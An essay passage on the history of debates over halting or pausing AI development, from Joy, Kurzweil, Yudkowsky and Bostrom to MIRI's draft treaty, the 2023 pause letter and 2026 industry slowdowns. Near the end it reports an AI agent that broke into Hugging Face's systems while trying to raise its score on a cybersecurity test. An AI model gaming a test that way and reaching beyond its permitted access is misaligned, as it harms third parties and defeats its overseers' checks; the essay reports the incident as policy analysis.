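Joy and Kurzweil still disagreed about how well defence could work. Joy suspected that a perfect immune system was impossible, and perhaps undesirable because a species that nothing can harm stops evolving. He took this as a reason to limit access to information. Kurzweil expected defenders to stay ahead if they had enough money and freedom. In his endorsement, printed in Kurzweil's book, Joy wrote that their views differ "on the balance of promise and peril".

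Their agreement was mostly about disease and hardly touched AI. Kurzweil could name nanotechnology designs to give up because a nanomachine without its instructions is helpless. He expected an intelligent machine to find a way around any such safeguard, and he named no kind of AI that people should decline to build. His main strategy was to keep development open and subject to the market, and to encourage liberty and tolerance in society so that the machines would reflect them. "If this sounds vague, it is," he wrote. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, but thought no one could yet guarantee that a future AI would share human values.

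## The Friendly AI writers, 2001 to 2008: why a ban was thought worse than none

Kurzweil left the problem of making AI safe largely to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had proposed a design for an AI that would want to benefit people and keep that goal while rewriting itself. The Singularity Institute published the work on 15 June 2001 with an endorsement from Drexler. Most of it is about how such a mind would function, but in thirteen pages near the end Yudkowsky discusses policy and rejects both regulation and relinquishment.

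Yudkowsky thought that a badly designed AI could exterminate humanity, as Joy feared. But he objected that a ban would fail and leave people in more danger than if nobody had tried one.

### A technology that somebody need build only once

How complete a ban must be depends on the technology. Opponents of cloning or genetically modified food want to keep the technology from becoming common enough to change society, and they can succeed even if a few laboratories carry on. Yudkowsky thought that a strong enough backlash might keep human cloning rare, secret and expensive. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic" technologies, meaning that relinquishment fails if anyone develops them even once. He expected the first AI smarter than people to improve itself and develop other technologies very quickly, so its goals could determine what happened to everybody.

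The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Existential Risks* (2002), which studied dangers that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He thought imperfect regulation might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves in the natural environment.

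On this view, the gene-splicing pause of 1974 is weak evidence about AI. A biologist who broke the pause would have added a small risk, and the other laboratories' restraint would still have been useful. With a catalytic technology, everyone else's restraint only gains time. Yudkowsky did not make this comparison himself. His pages on regulation and relinquishment mention neither Asilomar nor the Baruch Plan, and he argued from the nature of the technology and from a low opinion of humanity's ability to act together.

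Joy repeatedly wrote in his *Wired* essay that "we" must relinquish these technologies. Yudkowsky replied that Joy was assuming "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess". He argued that if humanity could decide not to develop AI, it could far more easily decide to end world hunger. He expected at most an official policy against AI in the United States and most other countries, while computers kept improving everywhere.

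Before believing that anyone could turn the whole world away from computing, Yudkowsky wanted to see them get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. Joy had also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, to build a habit of relinquishment. Abolishing them is easier than stopping AI in some respects, because bombs need scarce materials and hardly any private business depends on them. But it is harder in another, because the nuclear powers would have to surrender weapons they already own and rely on, whereas nobody in 2001 had an advanced AI to give up. The Baruch Plan would have been a closer parallel, because in 1946 the Soviet Union refused to forgo a weapon it had not yet built.

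### Why time seemed to favour the evaders

Yudkowsky's stronger reason for thinking a ban impossible was that computing power kept growing under Moore's law. Nobody knew how much an AI would need. Yudkowsky thought the amount depended on how much the researchers understood, because people with faster machines can get by with less understanding.

He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line that starts far above human ability and slowly descends. The peaks beneath it are the best AI projects of the day, and AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. A ban might remove the highest peaks, but the line would keep descending until it reached a lower one. AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually somebody might create AI by accident.

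The difficulty of making an AI friendly would not fall in the same way, because it depends on depth of understanding. Suppose, on an invented scale, that building an AI takes a skill of 100 today and 5 points less each year, while making it friendly always takes 80. An open project with a skill of 90 can build an AI in two years and make it friendly. If a ban leaves only evaders with a skill of 60, they can build one in eight years but cannot make it friendly. Yudkowsky concluded that Friendly AI should come as soon as possible after computers became powerful enough.

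In this example the ban gains six years, and the main dispute turned out to be whether those years were worth anything. The example also assumes that AI gets closer because chips get faster. By 2010 Yudkowsky's own institute was less sure of this. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that Moore's law would not solve it. If so, the line falls largely because researchers publish ideas, and a ban that stopped most of them would make it fall more slowly.

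### Impossible or harmful

Yudkowsky made two independent claims about relinquishment, that nobody can achieve it and that trying to achieve it does harm. A campaign for an impossible goal may do no harm. He thought that turning the United Nations into a worldwide democracy was hopeless too, for example, but he did not suggest that asking for it was dangerous. And a ban with a fair chance of success could still be a bad bet if failure did enough harm.

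He expected even a campaign that never changed the law to do harm. If the public came to believe that AI was evil, safety work would get the same reputation, and researchers would be less willing to learn about safety. Funding for AI would shrink while chips kept improving.

A campaign that won a ban would do more damage, because the ban would end open discussion of Friendly AI in universities, take every project out of public view and give the lead to countries or groups less likely to care about safety. Kurzweil had also warned that bans drive work underground. Yudkowsky added that the people working underground would be cut off from what others had learned about making AI safe.

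It is hard to say how much worse the evaders would be. In 2001 few AI researchers were working on the problem, so a law-abiding laboratory might have known little more about it than a secret one. Yudkowsky also conceded that public hostility might hamper careless projects more than careful ones. He agreed with Joy that a ban would slow AI considerably, but he considered the delay a disadvantage because whoever finally built an AI would have much more powerful computers.

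Yudkowsky thought relinquishment appealed to people for psychological reasons. People who hear of a threat want to run from it or feel in control of it, he thought, and will not accept that some risks are necessary. He therefore expected campaigners not to plan for failure. This may describe some of them, but a person could easily support a ban and also pay for safety research in case the ban did not hold. Yudkowsky also thought it verged on fantasy to hope for a campaign with enough scientific knowledge and maturity to avoid the harm he feared. His only evidence for this was his experience of how people argue about technology.

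### Weighing 20 percent against 60

Yudkowsky put numbers on his argument in a mailing-list post of 30 April 2001, *Re: Keeping AI at bay*. He was answering Eugene Leitl, who had written that Joy was right and had compared AI developers to parents who let their children play Russian roulette. Yudkowsky supposed that relinquishment had a 1 percent chance of removing the risk to humanity altogether. In the other 99 percent of cases, rogue groups would build AI or nanotechnology in secret, with a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 20 percent if development went ahead openly.

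The risk under relinquishment is then 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 percent, almost three times the risk of going ahead. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who still preferred relinquishment must be treating a 20 percent risk and a 60 percent risk as the same total disaster, and accused Joy of doing so.

These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. *Creating Friendly AI* uses a 90 percent risk instead of 60 and a 5 percent chance of success instead of 1. The numbers are still useful for working out what the argument depends on. If a ban succeeds with probability *s*, and success removes the risk, the remaining risk is (1 − *s*) × 60 percent. This is lower than the 20 percent risk without a ban only when *s* is greater than two-thirds. A ban with an even chance of success would leave a 30 percent risk, which is worse than having no ban. If the 60 percent is replaced with the 90 percent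 from *Creating Friendly AI*, the ban would need about a 78 percent chance of success.

In general, a ban is worth trying if its chance of success is greater than 1 minus the ratio of the risk from open development to the risk from evaders. If open development carried a 50 percent risk and the evaders a 60 percent risk, a 17 percent chance of success would be enough. If the two groups were equally dangerous, any chance would do. The argument therefore depends heavily on Yudkowsky's belief that careful developers would be about three times as safe as the evaders. It also depends on his low estimate of a ban's chances. If a ban had a 1 percent chance of success, it would be better only if open development were almost as dangerous as secret development.

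### Holding the horses

Leitl wanted a delay rather than a permanent ban. He made fun of the word "relinquishment" and wanted people to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky replied that he had explained why slowing down increases risk, and that he would not accept Leitl's position unless Leitl explained in at least as much detail why it reduces risk.

That was a fair request, and Leitl's message contains no such explanation, but *Creating Friendly AI* supplies part of one. If making an AI friendly depends on understanding rather than computing power, theorists can work on it before anyone can build an AI, as Yudkowsky was doing, and each year of delay would give them another year to work. He wrote that delaying research on Friendly AI would not make the problem any easier. That is true, but a pause could delay the building of AI while letting the safety research continue. He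 would have answered that a ban would damage the safety research and that computers would meanwhile become more powerful.

A pause changes the calculation. If it holds, open development resumes afterwards with a lower but nonzero risk. If it fails, the evaders may be more or less dangerous than they would have been before the delay. Let *H* be the percentage risk when the pause holds and *E* the percentage risk when evaders build AI during it. Going ahead at once still carries a 20 percent risk, so the pause is better when its chance of holding is greater than (*E* − 20) ÷ (*E* − *H*).

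| Assumption | Risk if restraint holds | Risk if evaders build AI | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent ban removes all risk | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| A pause allows safer development later | 5% | 60% | 73% |
| The evaders also learn from the safety research | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| Better computers make evaders more dangerous | 5% | 80% | 80% |

The pause in the second row needs a slightly higher chance of holding than a permanent ban does, because some risk remains when it ends. But it has to hold only until researchers are ready, so it might well be more likely to hold. The third row gives Leitl's argument the most support. If safety research spread so widely that even the evaders' risk fell below 20 percent, a pause that was certain to fail would still be better than going ahead at once.

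The zero in the first row favors the ban, because relinquishing only AI would leave people to face nanotechnology without an AI's help. Yudkowsky was very pessimistic about nanotechnology. If it still left a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the ban would need an 80 percent chance of holding. Neither man could show how fast safety research would advance during a delay, because in 2001 there was hardly any such research.

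### Rules that nobody could check

Yudkowsky also opposed a law that would let AI development continue but require every AI to be friendly, even if the law prescribed his own design. He compared such a law with the Foresight Guidelines' rule about encrypted blueprints. An inspector can fairly easily check whether an engineer has followed that rule.

Some features of his design would be harder to check, but inspectors could still do it. One was that an AI should treat what its programmers tell it about its goals as evidence of what they really want, not as the final definition. Inspectors could not check other features at all. The AI and its programmers had to share a single purpose, which he called "unity of will", so that neither was trying to restrain the other. The programmers also had to avoid deceiving themselves about their motives when teaching the AI. He asked how anyone would verify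 either requirement.

Yudkowsky likened such a law to one that required programmers to write modular code, which is code in well-separated parts. If a programmer does not understand the idea, the law can only force them to write code that looks modular. AI developers had already claimed superficial resemblances, advertising systems as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain when those systems could not compete with an earthworm's. A useful law would have to let a court tell whether a developer had obeyed it, and obeying it would have to guarantee a Friendly AI. He did not believe that anyone could write such a law.

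Yudkowsky also did not trust legislators to choose the right rules. Most people he had heard from wanted unbreakable commands, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws that forbid robots to harm human beings. He thought an AI held back only by commands was already a failure, and his maxim was "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He preferred informal pressure from well-informed colleagues, who could use tests and lists of design features without relying on them completely.

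These are good reasons to doubt a law that requires friendliness, but they do not count against a ban. An inspector enforcing a ban has to find out whether somebody is building an AI, not what its goals are. The consultants of 1946 had solved a similar problem by making the operation illegal whatever its motive. Yudkowsky's argument against bans relied on the spread of computing power, and the only control on computers he considered was a worldwide turn away from them. He did not discuss limiting who could own the largest machines.

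Instead of regulation, he trusted that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to solve the safety problem. He thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that the board might mislead all the other projects.

This trust is reasonable only while there are few leading projects. Yudkowsky acknowledged that with a great excess of computing power, crude methods such as artificial evolution could match careful design, and a project that ignored safety would then finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten competing projects in those conditions, but not a hundred. If each project has a 2 percent chance of ignoring safety, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent with ten projects and 87 percent with a hundred. A rule that bound everyone would be most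 valuable in this situation, where informal pressure would be least reliable.

### Speeding up the technology one prefers

Yudkowsky's own policy was selective support. He wrote that the best way to influence the order in which technologies arrive is almost always "to pick the technology you like, then try to accelerate it". The main advantage of this policy is that it does not need a majority. A small group can get some research done immediately by funding it, whereas a campaign for a ban achieves nothing until a government acts. The Singularity Institute followed this policy by starting its own Friendly AI project and trying to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas.

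He wanted Friendly AI to be developed first because it would help people deal with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do less to help them make AI safe. He also believed that AI was safer than nanotechnology, but he considered this irrelevant.

Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI should come before nanotechnology. An early superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could shorten the window of vulnerability that worried Reynolds, and Bostrom thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

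On some assumptions, the order in which AI and nanotechnology arrive matters a great deal. Suppose that AI carries a 20 percent risk and nanotechnology a 30 percent risk, and that a successful AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If AI comes first, the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent. But if nanotechnology carries only a 10 percent risk and the extra time reduces the risk from AI to 5 percent, developing nanotechnology first gives a total of 14.5 percent. This is lower than the 20 percent risk of developing AI first, so AI should come second, even if people must face superintelligence eventually.

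Selective support only speeds technologies up, while Bostrom's policy also includes slowing them down, by force if necessary. He imagined a case in which a laboratory had built an assembler and dangerous replicators were much easier to make than defences. He thought the responsible nations should then agree on temporary limits and close monitoring, and compel any country they could not persuade. These limits need not amount to a ban on assemblers, but they go well beyond anything Yudkowsky would have accepted for AI in 2001 and somewhat resemble what Joy wanted. Bostrom had talked to Joy and thanks him in the paper.

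Bostrom was also more careful than Yudkowsky about whether bans are impossible. He thought a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult to achieve in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. These conditions can change, and Bostrom favoured more surveillance partly because it would make rules easier to enforce. He did not consider a temporary limit on AI, although he ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct.

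He viewed permanent restraint differently. His definition of an existential risk includes both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and he listed a world government that stopped technological progress for good as one possible disaster. By that definition, a completely successful, permanent worldwide ban might be a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky would be wrong to count it as free of risk in his illustration.

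### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the subject in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to go along, and a local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money.

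He classed speeding up a desirable technology as a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one as majoritarian and difficult, and halting one as usually unanimous and impossible. He wrote that raising $100 million is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. Political movements can take decades, and history books mostly leave out the ones that failed.

Which strategy AI requires depends on how powerful a single AI can become. Yudkowsky described several possibilities:

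- If most AIs are friendly and can protect people from the rest, and no early AI can cause a global catastrophe, a majoritarian strategy is enough. Laws could require researchers to report their safety methods and could penalise those whose AIs cause damage.
- If the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence gains a decisive lead, one group has to make that AI friendly before anyone else gets there. The strategy is local, but the technical problem is extremely difficult.
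- If any later AI can destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, every developer has to succeed every time. Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed in this case, because anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs.

He thought a sudden jump in intelligence was the most likely course, so he planned for one. If no jump came, he expected to be able to switch to a majoritarian strategy, whereas people who planned for slow progress would have no second chance if they were wrong.

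The classification is clearer than his 2001 argument, and it treats slowing AI down as a separate category. But it draws a sharper line between slowing and halting than there would be in actual politics. If all but five countries stopped developing AI, the ban would fail as a unanimous strategy but might work quite well as a majoritarian one. Whether it was worth attempting would depend on what people did with the extra time, as in the dispute with Leitl.

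The institute's 2010 paper is milder still. Yudkowsky and colleagues described Joy's position as a call for global regulation and restriction of AI. They replied that a well-designed AI could help cure diseases and reduce the danger of nuclear war, and that these benefits and the competitive advantage from AI would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce". In 2001 Yudkowsky had called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". The 2010 paper does not repeat his claim that attempting it would do harm, and it recommends research into how countries could cooperate and avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

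The competitive advantage also depends on the AI being safe. A country that expected its AI to kill its own citizens would gain nothing by building it first, so it would have little reason to break a treaty. Governments have more reason to break one when they disagree about the danger, or when each believes that its own AI will be the safe one.

### An interest in going ahead

The people who made these arguments wanted AI. Yudkowsky worked for an institute whose purpose was to build it, and *Creating Friendly AI* solicits donations and describes supporting the institute as one of the most effective ways to help. He imagined that a Friendly AI might offer everyone alive the choice of living on inside a computer, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System each. Bostrom noted that many people badly want to live long enough to reach such a future. He wrote that, on one view of what matters,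 a delay long enough for almost everyone now alive to die first would itself be an existential disaster, but he did not say whether that view was right.

Yudkowsky answered that his work followed from his beliefs about risk. He wrote that he had picked AI "because of the enormous implications, not in spite of them", and that the institute existed because trying hard to develop Friendly AI was safer than waiting or developing something else first. In the 2008 chapter he wrote that at the start of his career he had also considered working on enhancing human intelligence, but had decided it would probably come too late to matter. He added that he might "switch jobs" if somebody found a method easier and safer than AI.

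There is no reason to doubt Yudkowsky's sincerity, but the dates complicate this answer. The institute set out in 2000 to accelerate AI, before he had fully accepted that safety was a separate problem. His arguments against waiting therefore supported something he had already decided to do. This is a reason to check his assumptions, particularly the low risk he assigned to open development, but it does not make them false. He also later changed his mind and supported an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI.

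## How the replies have fared, 2015 to 2026

Most people who rejected relinquishment between 2000 and 2008 relied on predictions that AI work would be easy to hide, that rival countries would never agree to stop it, and that careful developers would do better without a ban. There is now some evidence on all three, most of it from after 2022.

### Whether AI fits in a basement

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected falling computing costs to bring AI within reach of a lone hacker. So far, the most capable models have instead needed more hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, notes that frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes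 them on machines that only ASML supplies.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. By 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. A rough calculation shows how much hardware an inspector would be looking for. If one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,000 chips for 100 days. The hardware costs around $90 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 chips. Someone with 16 chips in a basement would need about 50 years to complete the same run.

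Reynolds warned in 2003 that inspectors looking for nanotechnology would find nothing like an enrichment plant. A building with thousands of AI chips is fairly similar to one, since it uses a lot of electricity and its owner has to buy the chips from a few suppliers. Reynolds also expected telltale equipment to appear only when it was too late for a ban. For AI, such equipment appeared before anyone had built a superintelligence, but after the technology had become a large industry.

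The evidence on the other side comes from models that took much less computation to train. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues count both as near the frontier in 2025. On the same assumption about chip speed, 2,000 chips could train the DeepSeek model in two months. Both companies published their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models. Limiting training cannot undo such a release, just as Joy argued that people cannot take knowledge back. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling how people use one would require far more intrusive measures.

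Followers also catch up quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

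Better algorithms are the most serious problem for detection because they keep reducing the computing power needed to train a capable model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today. Their treaty would prohibit training above that level.

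| Years of progress | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2.5 days |

Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimates, the invention of the transformer, the design that current language models use, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress.

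Yudkowsky was therefore broadly right that the line would keep falling, though it started much higher than he imagined, and new ideas account for much of the fall. He was wrong that advanced AI would first appear in a basement, but someone could still build it in one if research continues. New ideas come from people, and Scher and colleagues think that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. A government could interview a group that small, but monitoring it would be much harder than monitoring a data centre.

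### The pause letter of 2023

An open letter in March 2023 tested whether AI developers would do what the biologists had done in 1974. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories soon after publication, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

Like the Berg letter, the 2023 letter asked for a temporary halt to a limited kind of work. No leading laboratory complied. The eleven biologists who signed the Berg letter asked colleagues in a small field to put off experiments they might have done themselves. Most of the 2023 signers were not in charge of training large models, and the companies that trained them had products to sell. Musk founded his own AI company that year. Scher and colleagues report that he has since indicated he joined the race because he believed it would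 happen without him. Max More had predicted this sort of reasoning in 2000, when he argued that people would never agree to stop.

Kurzweil did not sign the open letter calling for a pause. He thought that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical and that those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that did not. He also pointed to AI's benefits in medicine, education and energy, and believed that developers could address the signatories' concerns in a more tailored way. He was applying his idea of fine-grained relinquishment from 2000 to AI, but he still did not name a kind of AI that people should decline to build. His objection about vagueness is easier to answer, since a rule can set a limit in computing operations. Companies have repeated his objection about falling behind ever since. Joy has taken no prominent part in the later argument about AI.

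### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter either, but his reason was that it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough–We Need to Shut It All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in Time on 29 March 2023, he called a six-month moratorium better than none but wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Under his proposal, governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

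In 2001 he had thought a ban was impossible and that attempting one would be harmful. He gave two main reasons for his new position. First, AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and he suggested that making superhuman AI safe might easily take half as long (excerpted in jacquesthibs, 2023). Second, he said people would not get to learn from a failed first attempt, because it would kill them.

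Yudkowsky already had the second reason in 2001, when he believed that a badly designed AI could exterminate humanity. But he later lowered his estimate of what careful developers could achieve. With his illustrative risks of 2001, 20 percent for open development and 60 percent for secret development, a ban needed a two-thirds chance of success. With risks of 95 and 98 percent, it needs only a 3 percent chance. Yudkowsky did not publish the 95 and 98 percent figures, but with risks that high he could come to support a ban without becoming much more hopeful that one would succeed.

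The technology had also developed in a way that suited Yudkowsky's original plan badly. *Creating Friendly AI* proposed a mind whose goals its programmers would design and explain to it. Modern developers instead train a model by automatically adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can set those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, used this to argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction.

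Scher and colleagues are at the pessimistic end of expert opinion. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. They argue that a 10 percent risk would justify a treaty, but that depends on how well the treaty would work. By the 2001 calculation, if open development carried a 10 percent risk and development by people evading a ban carried a 30 percent risk, the ban would again need a two-thirds chance of success.

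Yudkowsky has in effect adopted the position Eugene Leitl held in 2001. He had demanded that Leitl explain why delay would reduce the risk, and his own institute has since supplied much of that explanation.

### How the draft treaty would work

MIRI's technical governance team published the draft in November 2025. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, members of both houses of Congress were among those who had asked what legislation would help. The treaty would last until superintelligence could be built safely, which might take decades.

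The proposal would control AI development in three main ways. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. People could still use existing AI and develop narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

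An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the arrangement by unanimous consent. Any signatory could request an inspection at short notice. Penalties would begin with trade restrictions and extend, as a last resort, to cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. The draft deals with several of Yudkowsky's 2001 objections, some better than others.

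| Objection in 2001 | Provision in the draft | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is too divided to decide together | The United States and China agree first and press others to join | Both governments have to want it |
| Computing power reaches ever smaller groups | States track chips, restrict research and can lower the thresholds | Ideas are harder to track than chips |
| A ban gives the lead to evaders | Inspections, whistleblowers, sanctions and force | A state could run a covert project |
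| A ban ends open work on safety | Small models stay legal, and some larger safety runs could get approval | Researchers could not study the most dangerous systems |
| Nobody can verify that an AI is friendly | Inspectors check the size and method of training | Somebody must judge safety before the limits end |

The answer in the last row follows the consultants of 1946, who had made the operation illegal whatever its purpose. But governments face the question of what an AI wants again when they consider lifting the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one condition for lifting it, a research field that has been solving such problems for several years.

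The draft does not address his objection that a campaign against AI harms the reputation of safety research. Events since 2023 give that objection little support, as alarm seems to have made many researchers more willing to discuss safety in public. In July 2026, after three years of public warnings, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development.

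### Chips in place of uranium

If controlling AI requires an equivalent of uranium, as Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the 1946 plan implies, AI chips are the best candidate so far. They are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because advanced chips come from a few factories while uranium ore is found in many countries. But the number of chips needed for a given AI keeps falling, whereas a bomb will always need a certain amount of uranium or plutonium. The draft therefore also restricts research, which the consultants of 1946 had refused to do. Of the two proposals, only MIRI's is relinquishment in Joy's sense.

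The draft also relies on inspection, which those consultants had rejected for atomic energy because peaceful and military work looked so alike. AI chips raise a similar problem because the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to tell the difference. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually reduce the need for visits, but say remote methods of checking chips are at an early stage. Their treaty could begin without the new mechanisms, so it avoids the mistake made with denatured fuel in 1946.

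Baruch had insisted that no country could veto its own punishment. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could block a Council decision. But a country with credible evidence of a violation could act alone, and the Council would then review any cyberattack or military strike. Acheson and Lippmann had said in 1946 that countries would act alone whatever the treaty provided. The arrangement may be more acceptable to China than Baruch's plan was to the Soviet Union, but it lets each side judge whether the other has broken the treaty and use force, even if that judgment is mistaken.

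The draft gives less warning of a violation than the 1946 plan was meant to give. Because the chips would still exist, a country that broke the agreement could possibly train a dangerous model quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if everyone dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose the weaker version because they thought governments were more likely to accept it.

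The replies to Joy still look largely right about the willingness of governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to agree to a halt. MIRI sets out a path that begins with joint commitments and limited exchanges of information, then adds secure channels between officials. There has since been some movement in that direction. In 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline doesn't oblige either country to stop anything. The two countries are at least closer to equal in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, so neither would be asking the other to accept its monopoly while a treaty took effect.

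In June 2026 Anthropic itself suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. One critic in the article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. The missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a more encouraging precedent than the Baruch Plan because both sides destroyed weapons under inspection, but the inspectors were counting missiles, which, unlike AI, have no civilian use.

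### Asilomar again, and mirror life

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar. The participants produced 23 principles, which thousands of people later signed. They cover research funding, values and long-term risks, and one calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that improve or copy themselves.

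The Asilomar AI Principles were drawn up at the site of the 1975 conference and drew on its reputation, but they used little of its method. Researchers did not pause their work beforehand, and the principles did not defer any experiment. The NIH had turned the biologists' recommendations into conditions for grants, but no agency did the same with the AI principles, which are too general for an inspector to apply. They may be most useful as an agenda, and *What might an international treaty on the development of AGI look like?* suggests that they could help identify the issues a treaty should cover. Katja Grace had pointed out in 2015 that the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do. The 2017 principles mostly concerned systems that nobody could yet build, and a laboratory could sign them without giving anything up.

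Biologists have since attempted something closer to what Joy wanted. The molecules of living things are handed, like gloves. Proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and DNA contains right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that people's immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

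Nobody could make a mirror cell at the time, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. Some of them had been working towards one themselves. They were therefore trying to give up a technology before it existed. Piller had called this Joy's most provocative idea, and Lewis had thought it premature for nanotechnology. The scientists' proposal also went further than the Berg letter, which asked only for a delay.

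Mirror life is an easier case than AI for several reasons. The dangerous step is making a whole cell that can copy itself, which is fairly easy to tell apart from making single mirror molecules. Those molecules may be useful as drugs, and the scientists did not ask anyone to give them up. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, and an army would have as little control over them as Nixon thought it had over ordinary germs. Giving up only mirror cells is what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, though it also limits a line of research, as Joy had proposed. Two years without a mirror bacterium are not yet evidence that the restraint works, because nobody could have made one in that time. The restraint will be tested when a laboratory is able to make one.

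### Companies that slow themselves down

AI companies began to restrain themselves in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that this is difficult because a company that slows down alone loses ground, even though all of them might be safer if they all slowed down. That July, an AI agent trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

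Such incidents weaken Yudkowsky's 2001 premise that the most advanced projects would also be the most likely to solve the safety problem. They also show that a company can pause without a treaty. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

In September, the head of Anthropic called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American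 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

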